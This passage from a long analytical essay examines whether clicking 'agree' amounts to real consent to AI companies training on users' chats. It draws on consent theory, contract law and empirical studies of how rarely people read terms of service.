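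It is harder to say whether Sabrina has consented. A diner who says she doesn't consent to the prices on the menu still owes for the meal she orders. But she can eat somewhere else, whereas Sabrina's community meets on only one platform. Her objection is strongest against a platform that starts training AI on people's data after they have settled there. It is weaker for someone opening a first chatbot account, who has nothing to leave behind and can turn training off.

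### Uses that nobody can describe in advance

A company could fix some of these problems with a clearer question and a real way to refuse, but Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argue that this would not be enough. In *Big Data’s End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Communications of the ACM, 2014), they point out that much of the value of large-scale data analysis lies in uses nobody anticipated, so a company can't describe them when it collects the data.

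Their example is Target, the American retail chain. Its analysts studied what women on its baby-shower registry had bought and isolated their distinctive shopping habits. They then looked for similar purchases in other customers' records to find out who was likely to be pregnant. A shopper couldn't have agreed in advance to what her shopping would give away, because nobody knew about the pattern until the analysts found it. (She also didn't need to be on the registry, so other people's consent had exposed her.)

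Even when a company knows its plans, Barocas and Nissenbaum think it faces a "transparency paradox," because a notice simple enough to follow leaves out details that matter, and one that includes them would confuse even sophisticated readers. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (Kang and McCosker, 2026) found plenty of non-committal language in the terms of 13 platforms, and limited information about how long the platforms keep data or whom they share it with. The paradox may explain this, or companies may find vagueness useful.

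AI training extends the problem over a longer period. Under Anthropic's five-year retention period, a chat that a user made available for training in late 2025 could be used in 2030 to train a model for purposes nobody has thought of yet. Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025) describes a hypothetical voice actor who agrees to record an audiobook and whose voice an AI system later uses to endorse a politician. The post adds that a model can't truly unlearn what it learned from someone's data.

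Solove calls the right to withdraw essential because it gives people a way out even if their original consent was poor. But Claude's training setting doesn't let people withdraw their data from models that Anthropic has already trained.

One reply is that people often consent to open-ended things. Someone who leaves her body to medical science doesn't know what researchers will do with it, but she can consent to a kind of use without hearing every instance, as long as she understands that it is open-ended and roughly where its limits are. By that standard, a user who knows that Anthropic will train future models on her chats, and is happy with that, has consented, even though neither she nor Anthropic knows what those models will do.

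That seems right, but it depends on there being limits. Barocas and Nissenbaum draw a comparison with medicine, where reviewers judge whether an unusual or dangerous study is worth its risks before a volunteer sees the consent form. Her signature is one protection among several, which also explains why it may be tolerable that patients skim what they sign. A chatbot user has fewer protections. OpenAI's terms allow the company to use her chats to "develop" its services, which could include services that don't exist yet.

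How much this matters depends on how a later use could harm the user. The voice actor could lose work and her reputation, while someone who asked for a pancake recipe has little to fear from any future model. Unforeseen uses are therefore a serious objection when the material is intimate, identifies someone or is part of how the user earns a living, but a weak one for much of the rest. A single setting covers both kinds of material, so the choice a user makes for the recipe also applies to the sister's symptoms.

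### Solove's weak licence

Solove shares most of these complaints. He thinks that silence "signifies nothing" and that ticking a box is better but still poor evidence of consent. After more than 25 years of studying privacy, he says he bases his own decisions about it on "a wild guess". But he would not abolish privacy consent. He argues that people would rarely be free to choose anything if the law overrode every choice made in ignorance or under pressure, and that some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services.

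He proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky consent", which would give a company only a limited licence to use data. The company would have to obtain consent without trickery and by means that suit the risk. It could not use the data in ways that defeat people's reasonable expectations or expose them or society to unreasonable risk. It would also have to put the interests of the people whose data it holds before its own.

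Solove writes that many current laws let a company train AI on people's data if it adds a sentence to its privacy notice or makes people accept a disclosure. Under his rule, neither would be enough if people could not reasonably have expected the training. This would protect someone who posted on a forum in 2012, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. It might do little for someone who opens a chatbot account in 2026, because the large developers have made training on chats normal. Solove ties reasonable expectations to social norms rather than to what each person expects, but norms also follow what companies do. The duty to put users first would be harder for a chatbot company to meet, because it would have to show that training by default serves users and not mainly the company.

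He also argues that clearer consent can make matters worse, because a company with a record of people clicking "accept" may feel entitled to do more with their data. If so, Anthropic's pop-up gave the company a stronger claim to use the data than a silent default would have, whether or not users thought harder about the choice.

Elettra Bietti, in *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019), argues that agreeing to terms of service can't change anyone's moral rights or obligations, and that asking for this consent harms people by burdening them with decisions they can't meaningfully make. Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, agree that existing consent mechanisms are an illusion, but they criticize most writers for never committing to a defensible theory of consent or looking seriously at how to improve consent in practice.

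Their complaint has some force against Solove. Solove says that to judge the risks of giving an organisation his data, he would need to question its engineers, inspect its algorithms and review its security. Hardly anyone could take a job or get married if consent required that much investigation. Ben-Shahar points out that people often choose well with less information, by relying on reputation, ratings and advice. A test as strict as Solove's would also rule out the consent of a user who read Anthropic's small print, left the switch on because she wanted to help and has never regretted it.

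Under Solove's weak licence, her choice would remain valid, but Anthropic could do no more with her chats than with those of a user who accepted without looking.

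## The case that consent can be valid without recording a preference

Some philosophers and contract theorists treat consent and preference as different kinds of thing. A user who never noticed the training clause might have permitted the training, but it would still be a mistake to count her among the people who want it. Defenders of click-through consent and most of its critics expect permission and preference to go together. If these theorists are right, the two sides are partly arguing about different questions.

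Most of this work concerns surgery, sex and contracts, and much of it predates chatbots. It starts from the idea that consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, while merely wanting the act cannot. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd wrote that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake" (quoted by Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent*).

A person can also permit something she doesn't want. Suppose a host tells a guest that he may smoke on the balcony but hopes he won't. He does her no wrong if he smokes, even though she would rather he didn't. An economist could rightly say that she must prefer something about the arrangement, or she would have refused. She would rather give permission than seem rude, but that is a preference about giving permission, not about his smoking.

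### Four patients and an unread click

Medicine has clear examples of every combination of wanting and consenting.

| | Consents | Does not consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants it** | A patient looks forward to a cataract operation and signs the form. | During knee surgery, a surgeon removes a mole that the patient had long wanted gone, without having asked her. |
| **Does not want it** | A patient dreads a bowel operation and signs the form. | A hospital develops a product from a patient's tissue without asking him, and he would have refused. |

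The patient who dreads her operation still prefers it to leaving the disease untreated, and her signature shows that, just as Ben's click showed that he valued the chatbot bundle overall. But if her surgeon assumed from her signature that she welcomed the operation, he would be surprised when she cancelled after learning that a drug would work as well. Her dread doesn't make her consent invalid, because if it did, surgeons could hardly ever operate.

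The mole case is harder, because the patient got something she wanted. The law still treats the operation as a wrong, because the surgeon didn't let her exercise her right to decide. In 1914 New York's highest court held that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. In a 1915 Michigan case that Sommers cites, the trial judge told the jury that such an operation is unlawful however successful it is.

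Someone who clicks "agree" without reading the terms could be in any of the table's four positions. Theories of consent differ on whether that click is valid consent, which determines the column. The row depends on what the user thinks of the training, which no theory of consent can determine and which she may never have considered.

### Whether consent is a state of mind or an act

Hurd and another legal theorist, Larry Alexander, hold that consent is a state of mind. For Alexander, to consent is roughly to decide to give up one's complaint against what someone else does, which a person can do without wanting the other to do it. *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) explains that, on this view, telling the other person is useful because it lets him know he may go ahead, but the permission exists before he is told.

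The philosopher Tom Dougherty has argued that consent, like a promise, requires both a suitable attitude and the communication of it. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) reply in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that this is true of promises but not of consent. Hurtig quotes John Kleinig as holding a strong version of the view that consent requires communication, in which a communicative act "must have occurred" before anyone's moral position changes. Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, rejects all of these accounts but agrees that consent requires some kind of behaviour, which need not be speech.

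Suppose a woman decides that the children next door may pick her apples but doesn't tell them, and they pick some. If consent is a state of mind, they have not wronged her, though they may deserve a scolding because they didn't know she had agreed. If consent requires communication, they have taken her apples without it.

These theories also differ on whether clicking "agree" without reading the terms counts as consent. Preston (2015), in *Please Note*, writes that people click "without forming a single thought relative to the legal obligations" that follow. If that is true of a particular ChatGPT user, she has not decided to give up any complaint about training, so on Alexander's view she hasn't consented to it, though OpenAI might not be to blame for believing she had. A user who thinks "whatever is in there is fine" has formed an attitude, so whether she has consented depends on whether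 that attitude extends to training.

Kleinig's view is more favourable to the company because it treats pressing a button to agree as a communicative act, whatever the user is thinking. But what she communicates is no more specific than what OpenAI can reasonably take her to mean. OpenAI can take her to accept its terms, but since so few people open them, it can hardly assume she has considered training and allows it. Dougherty's combined view requires both a communication and an attitude, and she may have supplied only the communication.

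People who use ChatGPT without an account have communicated even less. Someone who asks it about dinner may be happy for OpenAI to train on her question, but she has not said so. On the view that consent must be communicated, it is hard to see what hers would consist of.

The theories divide the other way on Sabrina, the moderator who told interviewers not to take her continued work as consent. If consent is an attitude, she hasn't given it, because she still objects. If it is a communicative act, her protest matters only if it reaches the platform, and she made it to researchers. Alexander's side seems to describe her better. But a company with millions of users can't know what each of them thinks, so it has a practical reason to rely on what they do.

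For all their differences, none of these theories makes consent depend on liking the act or hoping that it happens.

### Satisfying the rules without authorising anything

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp separated two things that hospitals call informed consent. One is autonomous authorisation, which a patient gives when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without being controlled by someone else. Going along with a doctor's orders isn't enough, because she has to take responsibility for the decision and give the professional the authority to carry it out.

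The other sense of consent is consent that counts under an institution's rules. A hospital has it when the right person has signed the right form after hearing the required information. A 15-year-old who fully understands her treatment may authorise it autonomously even though the hospital needs a parent's signature. An adult who signs a form he hasn't understood satisfies the rules but has authorised little. Faden and Beauchamp thought the rules should be judged against the standard of autonomous authorisation.

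Under contract law's duty to read, American courts generally hold people to terms they have outwardly accepted, whether or not they read them. Barnes, in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, describes courts as having kept to this rule through more than a century of academic objections. A user who presses "Accept" without looking will therefore often have consented in the institutional sense, though she hasn't autonomously authorised the training if she doesn't know about it.

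A company can be right that its users consented in the institutional sense, meaning that their agreement met the rules for consent, even if critics are right that most users did not actually authorise anything. Neither sense requires users to want the training, just as a patient can consent to an operation in both senses while dreading it.

### Barnett's argument for unread terms

The contract theorist Randy Barnett thinks that people can give more than this formal kind of consent to terms they haven't read. In *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002), he argues that a contract rests on consent to be legally bound, and that a person can show she intends to be bound without knowing every term. He traces much of the hostility to standard forms to the idea that a contract is a promise. On that view, a buyer who hasn't read a clause can't have promised to honour it, because it seems impossible to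 promise something without knowing what it is.

He even doubts that promises require such knowledge. In one example, a person tells a close friend to write down a request and seal it in an envelope, and promises to do whatever it is. The promise may be rash, but it is still intelligible. On this view, a ChatGPT user who knows that there are terms and presses the button has agreed to them, whatever they contain.

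Barnett therefore defends *Hill v. Gateway* and *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991). In *Shute*, the US Supreme Court enforced a clause printed on a cruise ticket that required the Shutes, a couple from Washington State, to bring their injury claim in Florida. The clause bound them even though they had not bought the cruise out of a preference for Florida's courts.

However, he accepts that judges may examine some terms in standard forms more closely than negotiated ones. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, notes that his view, like Llewellyn's idea of blanket assent, relies on courts to exclude terms that nobody would reasonably expect. According to an abstract in Public Citizen's *Ching Paper*, one position in this debate is that people consent to "everything but the radically unexpected".

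For AI training, this limit works much like Solove's test of reasonable expectations. It would probably let a company train on chats from an account opened in 2026, but not on forum posts written years before chatbots existed. Meta's draft clause on copying business websites might well have astonished the owner of a Facebook Page.

Researchers can also measure what people expect. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2013) reports a survey asking Facebook users what they thought the site's unread terms contained. The users were right about many provisions, but a few terms were worse for them than they had expected. Ayres and Schwartz would presume such terms unenforceable unless the company had disclosed them prominently. Survey results like these would make Barnett's limit more specific, and a chatbot company could run the same kind of survey about its training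 clause.

But people can expect a term without wanting it, as most airline passengers expect a charge for changing a ticket. If every ChatGPT user expected OpenAI to train on their data and half of them hated the idea, the clause would pass the test, but OpenAI would learn nothing from that about how many users hated it.

### How ordinary people judge unread agreements

Barnett interprets consent by what a person's conduct conveys to others, so it matters what ordinary people take signing or clicking to mean. In an experiment by Wilkinson-Ryan, 100 people read about Kevin, who activates a credit card without reading the contract and then discovers a $5 fee for paying his bill online. Some people first saw a version in which the contract was 2 pages long, and others first saw one in which it was 15 pages long.

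People were more likely to think it reasonable to expect Kevin to read the contract when it was short (76 per cent) than when it was long (34 per cent). The length made almost no difference to whether they thought he had consented, with 86 per cent saying so for the short contract and 82 per cent for the long one. So at least 48 per cent of those with the long contract said he had consented without agreeing that it was reasonable to expect him to read it. More than 80 per cent of each group also wanted to ban hidden fees like this one.

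Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2020), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, went further by testing a scenario in which the seller lies. In it, a car salesman tells William that a payment plan has no fees. William signs the contract without reading it. The contract adds a $2.99 fee to every payment, and he would not have joined the plan had he known. The researchers based the scenario on a real enforcement case and presented it to 57 lay people and 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools.

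| Share who agreed | Lay people | Legally trained |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to make William pay | 32% | 21% |

Most of the lay people thought William had consented to a fee, even though they had read that he would have refused it. They can't have been using "consented" to mean that he preferred the deal with the fee. The legally trained group was more doubtful, and rightly so, because a buyer can normally cancel if the seller deliberately lied about something important.

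In another of their experiments, with 151 people, participants were about as likely to say that a customer had consented to a fee in the fine print when the seller had lied about it as when he hadn't. They were much less likely to say the customer had consented when the seller lied and the contract didn't mention the fee. People seem to care a great deal about what a contract says and rather little about how the signature was obtained. In *Intuitive Formalism in Contract* (2015), Wilkinson-Ryan describes this as a belief that contract law concerns the form of consent more than its content.

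Sommers found the same tolerance of deception outside contracts. In one story, Marvin will have ankle surgery only if his insurance covers it, and his doctor falsely says that it does. When 97 people rated his consent from 0 to 100, the average was about 67 and the most common answer was 100. People gave much lower ratings to consent obtained by a threat. In a different experiment, they rated a woman's consent to sex at about 76 when she agreed because the man lied about being married, but at about 31 when she agreed because he threatened to reveal her secret.

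One explanation would be that people equate consent with wholehearted wanting. A deceived person, unlike a threatened one, wants to go ahead at the time. Sommers tested this with a story in which a woman sleeps with her boyfriend's twin brother, believing he is her boyfriend. Although she wants to at the time, the average rating for consent was only about 26.

Sommers's better explanation is that people ask whether the lie concerned the essence of the act. In a study of 604 people, a customer in one story bought something only to earn reward points for a trip to Europe, intending to give the item away. Across this and two similar stories, participants thought a lie about the act itself, such as which item he was buying, undermined consent more than a lie about what the person cared about most, such as the points. By that standard, many people would probably treat AI training as incidental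 to using a chatbot and say that the user had consented, even if she cared about it more than anything else in the contract. None of these experiments tested that, and "essence" is hard to define. Sommers later tried two linguistic tests for it in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), and only one predicted people's judgments.

These studies are good evidence that people distinguish consent from preference, but weaker evidence that unread consent is valid, because people also seem to use the word "consent" to assign blame. Wilkinson-Ryan gave 149 people a story about Jill, who hasn't read the term in her new car's warranty that excludes vandalism. Half also learned that someone had scratched the car with a key. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that Jill had consented to the term was 5.55, against 4.66 among those who weren't told about the scratch, although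 Jill had done the same thing in both versions. The effect was smaller in a parallel story about home insurance.

Because people tend to blame the signer, a chatbot company also can't safely assume that users are happy with its training clause just because few object. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked 100 people what they would do after being deceived about a car loan. If the contract disclosed the fee, 73 per cent said they would simply accept it, compared with 15 per cent if it didn't. These were predictions about an imaginary loan, and people may well overstate how readily they would complain. Still, some users may have found the training clause, disliked it and blamed themselves for agreeing to it.

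### Permission that nobody understood

If consent and preference are separate, neither companies nor their critics can infer one from the other. A valid click may permit a company to train on a user's chats, but an analyst estimating support for training should not count it. A survey showing that most users dislike training would not prove that they hadn't permitted it, just as patients' fear of surgery would not prove that they hadn't consented to it.

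Critics can reply that this defense keeps the company's permission valid but removes the reason consent matters, which is that it lets people decide what others may do to them. Sommers makes this complaint about the lay idea of consent, which fixes in advance which facts a person needs to know, regardless of what she cares about. If a user didn't know she was allowing OpenAI to train on her questions about her sister's illness, it is hard to see what control the permission gave her.

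Barnett would answer that agreeing to unread terms is itself a way of exercising control. If people could bind themselves only to clauses they had studied, they would lose a freedom that most of them use every day. This is convincing for someone who knows that there are terms, has a rough idea of what they cover and decides not to read them. She has made a decision about her own affairs, and the limit on unexpected terms protects her from the worst results.

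The argument is much less convincing for the user Preston describes, who clicks without a thought, because she hasn't decided to defer to anyone. The envelope example also depends on a close friend having written the contents, since a friend can usually be trusted not to ask for too much. OpenAI drafts its terms in its own interest.

There may still be good reasons to hold the thoughtless user to the contract, such as Easterbrook's point that it would be expensive to make sure everyone had understood it. But these are reasons for having the rule, and they would apply just as well if she had no views about her data. A company that relies on them can say that the rules allow it to train on her chats, but not that it is respecting her decision about training, because she didn't make one.

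## Whether users know what they accept

Long before chatbots became popular, researchers studied how often people accept online terms without knowing what they contain. They tracked shoppers on real websites and put absurd clauses in the contracts of a fictitious website. Research on whether chatbot users know about the training clause is newer and relies mainly on asking people.

### How few people open the contract

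Bakos and colleagues followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence. The visitors belonged to a panel of American households that had let a research firm record every page they opened and how long they stayed on it. They were shopping for themselves, so they had little reason to appear more careful than they were.

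In an earlier version of the study, Bakos and colleagues detailed their method for 45,091 households and 66 companies in January 2007. People visit software sites for many reasons, such as finding a manual, so the researchers tried several definitions of a shopper. The choice of definition made little difference at the 56 companies that charged for their software.

| Who counts as a shopper | Visits | Visits that included the licence | Share |
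|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who viewed at least two pages | 120,545 | 55 | 0.05% |
| Anyone who viewed at least five pages | 67,769 | 50 | 0.07% |
| Anyone who began to pay | 5,509 | 5 | 0.09% |

When the researchers treated all of a person's visits to a company in one month as a single visit, the highest share was still only 0.17 per cent. These figures probably overstate how many people read the licence, because they counted anyone who stayed on the page for one second. Half of those who opened it left within about 29 seconds. The average licence was 2,277 words and would have taken eight to ten minutes to read.

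With so few readers, it is very unlikely that an informed minority was keeping licence terms reasonable for everyone else. In the earlier example of a seller who makes $10 on each buyer, two careful readers in 1,000 could deter only a harsh term worth less than about two cents per buyer to the seller. Bakos and colleagues made a similar calculation for a real term, a year of maintenance and support, which they estimated would cost the seller about 20 per cent of the product's price. Even if every reader refused to buy without it, a fifth of all shoppers, about 200 times the share they observed, would have to read the licence before including the term became profitable.

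The terms weren't necessarily bad. Bakos and colleagues point out that sellers may avoid harsh terms to protect their reputations, and the dispute over Meta's business terms showed that one reporter can tell the public what a contract contains. But in those cases reputation or the press protects buyers, so a company can't say that its terms must suit users because attentive shoppers have vetted them.

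The few people who did open licences did so more often at smaller companies and at companies that gave their software away, where they seem to have had more reason to be suspicious. If chatbot users behave the same way, they will be less likely to read the terms of a company as well known as OpenAI than those of an obscure one.

Bakos and colleagues left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at the checkout, though that click is much closer to how people accept a chatbot's terms. The American Law Institute, which drafts model rules for courts, had recommended this kind of click in the hope that more people would read the terms. Marotta-Wurgler tested the idea with the same browsing records in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), comparing 22 companies that required a click beside a link to the licence with 56 that only posted the licence somewhere on their sites.

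Requiring people to click "I agree" hardly increased the share who opened the licence. At companies that required the click, people opened the licence in 2 of the 381 visits in which they began to pay. At the other companies, they opened it in 4 of 4,485 such visits. Averaged over six ways of counting shoppers, requiring the click raised the share who opened the licence by 0.36 percentage points. That average depends heavily on one estimate, in which 3 of 205 buyers opened the licence, and without it the increase would be about 0.16 points. With so few readers, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but on any of these estimates at least 98 per cent of the people who clicked "I agree" had not opened the licence.

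### Giving up a child or a kidney

Browsing records show whether people opened a contract, but not what terms they would have tolerated. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tried to show what people risk by not reading. They had 543 students sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network, and 74 per cent accepted the privacy policy without opening it.

Every student then saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 per cent agreed. NameDrop's policies allowed it to share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. By the researchers' count, 98 per cent of the students missed these clauses. Those who refused the terms had spent about 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted,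 which suggests that reading sometimes changes what people do.

In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, an age group that tells pollsters it cares about privacy. This time the terms required anyone who joined NameDrop to give it a kidney, rather than a child, within six months and to pay for the operation. People without a spare kidney would owe a hand, a foot, an eyeball or something similar.

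Of the 500 participants, 83.4 per cent accepted the terms. Half of them spent less than 32 seconds on terms that needed at least 16 minutes. The privacy policy, which allowed NameDrop to switch on users' cameras and microphones without telling them, was accepted by 77.6 per cent without opening it. When the researchers asked about concerns, four people mentioned the organs and one mentioned the cameras.

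There are several reasons not to take these results at face value. The participants knew they were in a university study, and Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch accept that trust in the university may have made participants less careful. They also had little at stake, since the researchers had told them that they were evaluating a site before its launch and that they could delete their accounts afterwards. Someone who noticed the clause could reasonably have assumed that no court would enforce it.

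The researchers also had to infer that participants had missed the clauses if they didn't mention them, but someone who took the kidney clause for a joke might not have listed it as a concern. In the older group, 83 people refused the terms, although only four people mentioned organs. Most of those who refused must have had another reason, or at least gave a different one, and they had not spent noticeably longer on the page than those who accepted.

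The reading times are harder to dismiss, because nobody reads 4,741 words in half a minute, whether or not they trust the university. The experiments are therefore good evidence that most people didn't know what they were accepting, but much weaker evidence that they would accept anything. Llewellyn's blanket assent excluded unreasonable and indecent terms, so a participant could sensibly have accepted a social network's usual conditions without being willing to give up a kidney.

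The older participants also described their own habits inaccurately, saying they spent about 12 or 13 minutes on the terms when they joined real social networks. This is a reason for caution about any survey that asks people how carefully they accept terms or manage their privacy settings, including surveys of chatbot users.

### Whether clearer terms would help

People may skip contracts because they are long, dull and hard to find. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that making a software licence more prominent did little to get more shoppers to read it. Putting it one click closer raised the share who opened it by about 0.05 percentage points.

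She also found that people who read the licence were equally likely to buy whether or not it was one-sided. This is a second problem for the informed-minority theory, which depends on harsh terms putting readers off. A company could argue that if people who read the terms buy anyway, the others might have bought too. But so few shoppers read any terms that the comparison must rest on a small number of people, and it concerned software licences, not the use of private conversations.

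Showing people the text seems to work better than linking to it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80 per cent of the 64 people who saw only a link ticked the box without opening the policy. Others were shown the 451-word policy and looked at it for close to a minute, which is enough time to read roughly half of it at the usual speed of about 250 words a minute.

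People can look at a notice without taking it in. For *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) had a market research firm run a survey about risky sexual behaviour. The firm told respondents that the survey was part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before answering, they saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice. One version followed all the standard advice on clear titles, concrete examples and readable type, and another followed none of it. A control group saw a blank screen.

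Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested whether simplifying a privacy notice changed how well people understood it or how much they revealed. It had little or no effect, even though the policy said the researchers would sell people's answers, give them to insurance companies and not keep them secure. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* reports that people who saw the clearest version were very pleased with the policy, and that those who saw a blank screen were satisfied too. Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such notices are useless, so he and Chilton circulated their draft before they had any data to show colleagues that they had not designed the paper around the result.

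The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research group that applies psychology to public policy, got more encouraging results. Britain's business department commissioned it to run six online trials in 2018, with 7,953 participants in all. The team's 2019 report, *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies*, describes one in which 1,812 people saw a checkout page for a T-shirt and then answered eight questions about the seller's terms.

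People who saw only a link to the terms got about 3.4 of the eight questions right. Showing the full terms in a scrolling box raised the average score by 26 per cent. A short summary of four key terms raised it by 34 per cent when it used icons and by 36 per cent when it was written as questions and answers. People who saw a summary did much better on questions about the four terms it covered, and no worse on the others. The Behavioural Insights Team also found that more people opened a policy when they were told that reading it "only takes five minutes".

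The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. The Behavioural Insights Team told its participants that questions were coming and paid them about 10p for each right answer, whereas respondents to Ben-Shahar and Chilton's sex survey had nothing to gain from understanding the notice. Good design probably helps people who are already trying to understand. People opening a chatbot account usually want to use the chatbot, not study its terms, so they are more like the survey respondents. Even with the payment and the best summary, participants in the T-shirt trial got more than three of the eight questions wrong. In its guide for businesses, the Behavioural Insights Team (2019) lists shortening the full terms and simplifying their language among techniques with mixed evidence.

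Even people who read a policy may not base their beliefs on it. Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, showed a large sample of Americans short excerpts from real privacy policies. In one experiment, with 1,441 people, the excerpts concerned Facebook's use of facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails. Some people saw explicit wording, and others saw older wording so vague that it had caused companies trouble in court.

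The policy's wording made no measurable difference, even though many participants had read it closely. Participants often thought they had authorised practices they considered highly intrusive, even when they had seen only the vague version. Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers look at what the policy says, while other people rely on their experience of what companies do.

The clause in OpenAI's terms that permits training does not use the word "train", and a critic could reasonably ask for plainer wording. But if Strahilevitz and Kugler are right, many users would think they had authorised the training under either wording, and would find it equally creepy in both cases.

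### What chatbot users think happens to their chats

Most of this research predates ChatGPT, and none of it tested a training clause. Training may also be harder to understand than the usual terms of a software licence. Most people can work out what a ban on copying a program means, but they may have no clear idea what a model does with a conversation.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, studied 354 American adults who use chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Nearly three-quarters of them used ChatGPT for this. The researchers had examined 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of privacy control, including deleting a conversation, turning off the chatbot's memory and opting out of training. Each participant read about four of these controls, one at a time, and rated how much each would affect their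 willingness to use the chatbot and their sense of protection.

The training opt-out confused some participants. One didn't know whether the information "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Another said they didn't know enough about training to make an informed decision. The researchers had checked comprehension by asking everyone to pick the right definition of each control, and had excluded anyone who failed twice or more. Participants could evidently recognise what the opt-out was for without understanding the training they would be opting out of.

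According to Kwesi and colleagues, the switch also alerted many participants that a company might train on their conversations by default, which they had not considered. The researchers don't give a number, but this is the most direct evidence here that regular chatbot users can be unaware of the practice. These users were discussing anxiety, depression and trouble in their relationships.

The training opt-out ranked last of the nine controls on perceived protection. Kwesi and colleagues describe it as producing a large decrease, but their statistical model compares every control with the option to delete a conversation, which participants liked. The result means that the opt-out reassured people much less than the delete option did, not that they would rather have had no opt-out.

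Only 14 per cent of the participants who read about the training opt-out said they had used one in their emotional conversations, compared with 46 per cent for deleting a conversation. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the controls, about 157 people read about each one, and roughly 22 said they had used the opt-out.

Those who left the switch alone weren't necessarily content with training. Some had presumably never heard of it, others may have known about it and not minded, and others may have thought it wouldn't work. Across the whole study, 59 participants, about one in six, expressed deep resignation about privacy controls in general. One feared that a chatbot would reuse personal words in other people's sessions "no matter what I do". Someone who believes that has no reason to use the switch, even if they strongly dislike the training.

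Even people who clearly understood the training weren't always comfortable with it. Of these, 24 objected to companies profiting from their emotional disclosures, and one complained of "giving out valuable data for free". They were using chatbots anyway, which is roughly Ben's position.

Other chatbot users think the law protects them more than it does. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research in which many people believed that existing rules such as HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, protected their chats. Those rules don't cover most chatbot companies. Some of Strahilevitz and Kugler's participants made the opposite mistake, believing that companies had more permission than their policies had obtained.

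The 2026 study has limits as a guide to other people. Its participants judged imaginary chatbots and recalled their own past behaviour, and the NameDrop participants recalled theirs badly. The study left out anyone who avoids chatbots because of privacy worries. It also concerned some of the most sensitive things people type, and a person who asks for recipes may care much less. But the participants were confused about how training works, and people who ask for recipes have no obvious reason to understand that any better.

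### What ignorance rules out

A user who doesn't know that a contract allows AI training can't have compared it with the same contract without that clause, so her click can't express a preference about the clause. She may have an opinion about AI training, but she would have clicked whether she welcomed it or hated it.

How much acceptance reveals about what people want depends on how many of them know about the clause. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all people would mind a company training on their chats, and that anyone who minds and knows about the clause refuses the service. If only two people in 1,000 know, then 998 of every 1,000 who would mind will accept anyway. An analyst who sees someone accept should raise the estimated chance that the person doesn't mind from 50 per cent to only 50.05 per cent. If 40 per cent know, the estimate rises to 62.5 per cent. In reality it would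 rise by less, because people like Ben know about the training, mind it and still accept the service.

The share of chatbot users who know about training is surely much higher than two in 1,000, because they can hear about it from friends, the news or the settings page without opening the terms. Studies of contract reading measure only how many people could have learned something from the contract. Critics who conclude that nobody knows about the training because nobody reads the terms are overlooking these other sources, and nobody seems to have measured well how many people who don't read the terms know about the training anyway.

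Users who don't know about a clause may still have a settled willingness, of the kind Llewellyn and Barnett had in mind, to accept the terms that normally come with a service. The T-shirt trial is consistent with this. People who saw the clearer versions understood the seller's terms better, but they were no less interested in shopping there and trusted the company no less. Learning the details of ordinary terms like these seems to change few people's minds, so a click is fair evidence that a user accepts them as a package.

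Whether this willingness covers AI training depends on what the user thinks is normal, so a false belief is more serious than no belief. A user who has no idea what happens to her chats may be content to leave it to the company, within reason. But suppose the woman who typed in her sister's symptoms thought that medical privacy law protected them. She was willing to accept the usual terms because she believed the law already ruled out the use the company planned. If the company told both users plainly about the training, the first might not mind and the second might object, although the records of their consent would be identical.

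## Whether the choice follows the preference or the default

A user who knows that a company trains on her chats may still leave the training setting at its default. Her setting is evidence of what she wants only if people who want something different tend to choose a different setting.

Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio. If the signal is leaving the switch on, the ratio compares how often opponents of the training do so with how often everyone else does:

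likelihood ratio = P(leaves it on, if she opposes training) / P(leaves it on, if she doesn't)

When a user has left the switch on, an analyst multiplies the odds that the user is an opponent by the ratio. If the ratio is 1, opponents leave the switch on as often as other people do, so the analyst learns nothing from seeing it on. If the ratio is close to 0, hardly any opponents leave it on, so leaving it on is good evidence that the user doesn't object.

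### Silence from Meta's users

Calculating the ratio requires data on both what people want and what they did. A survey of Facebook and Instagram users provides data on what they want.

Meta began training AI on Europeans' posts in May 2025, after a Cologne court declined to stop it. According to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority, Datenschutz Hamburg, Meta would use the public data of all adult users in Europe unless they objected, which they could do at any time in the apps or through an online form.

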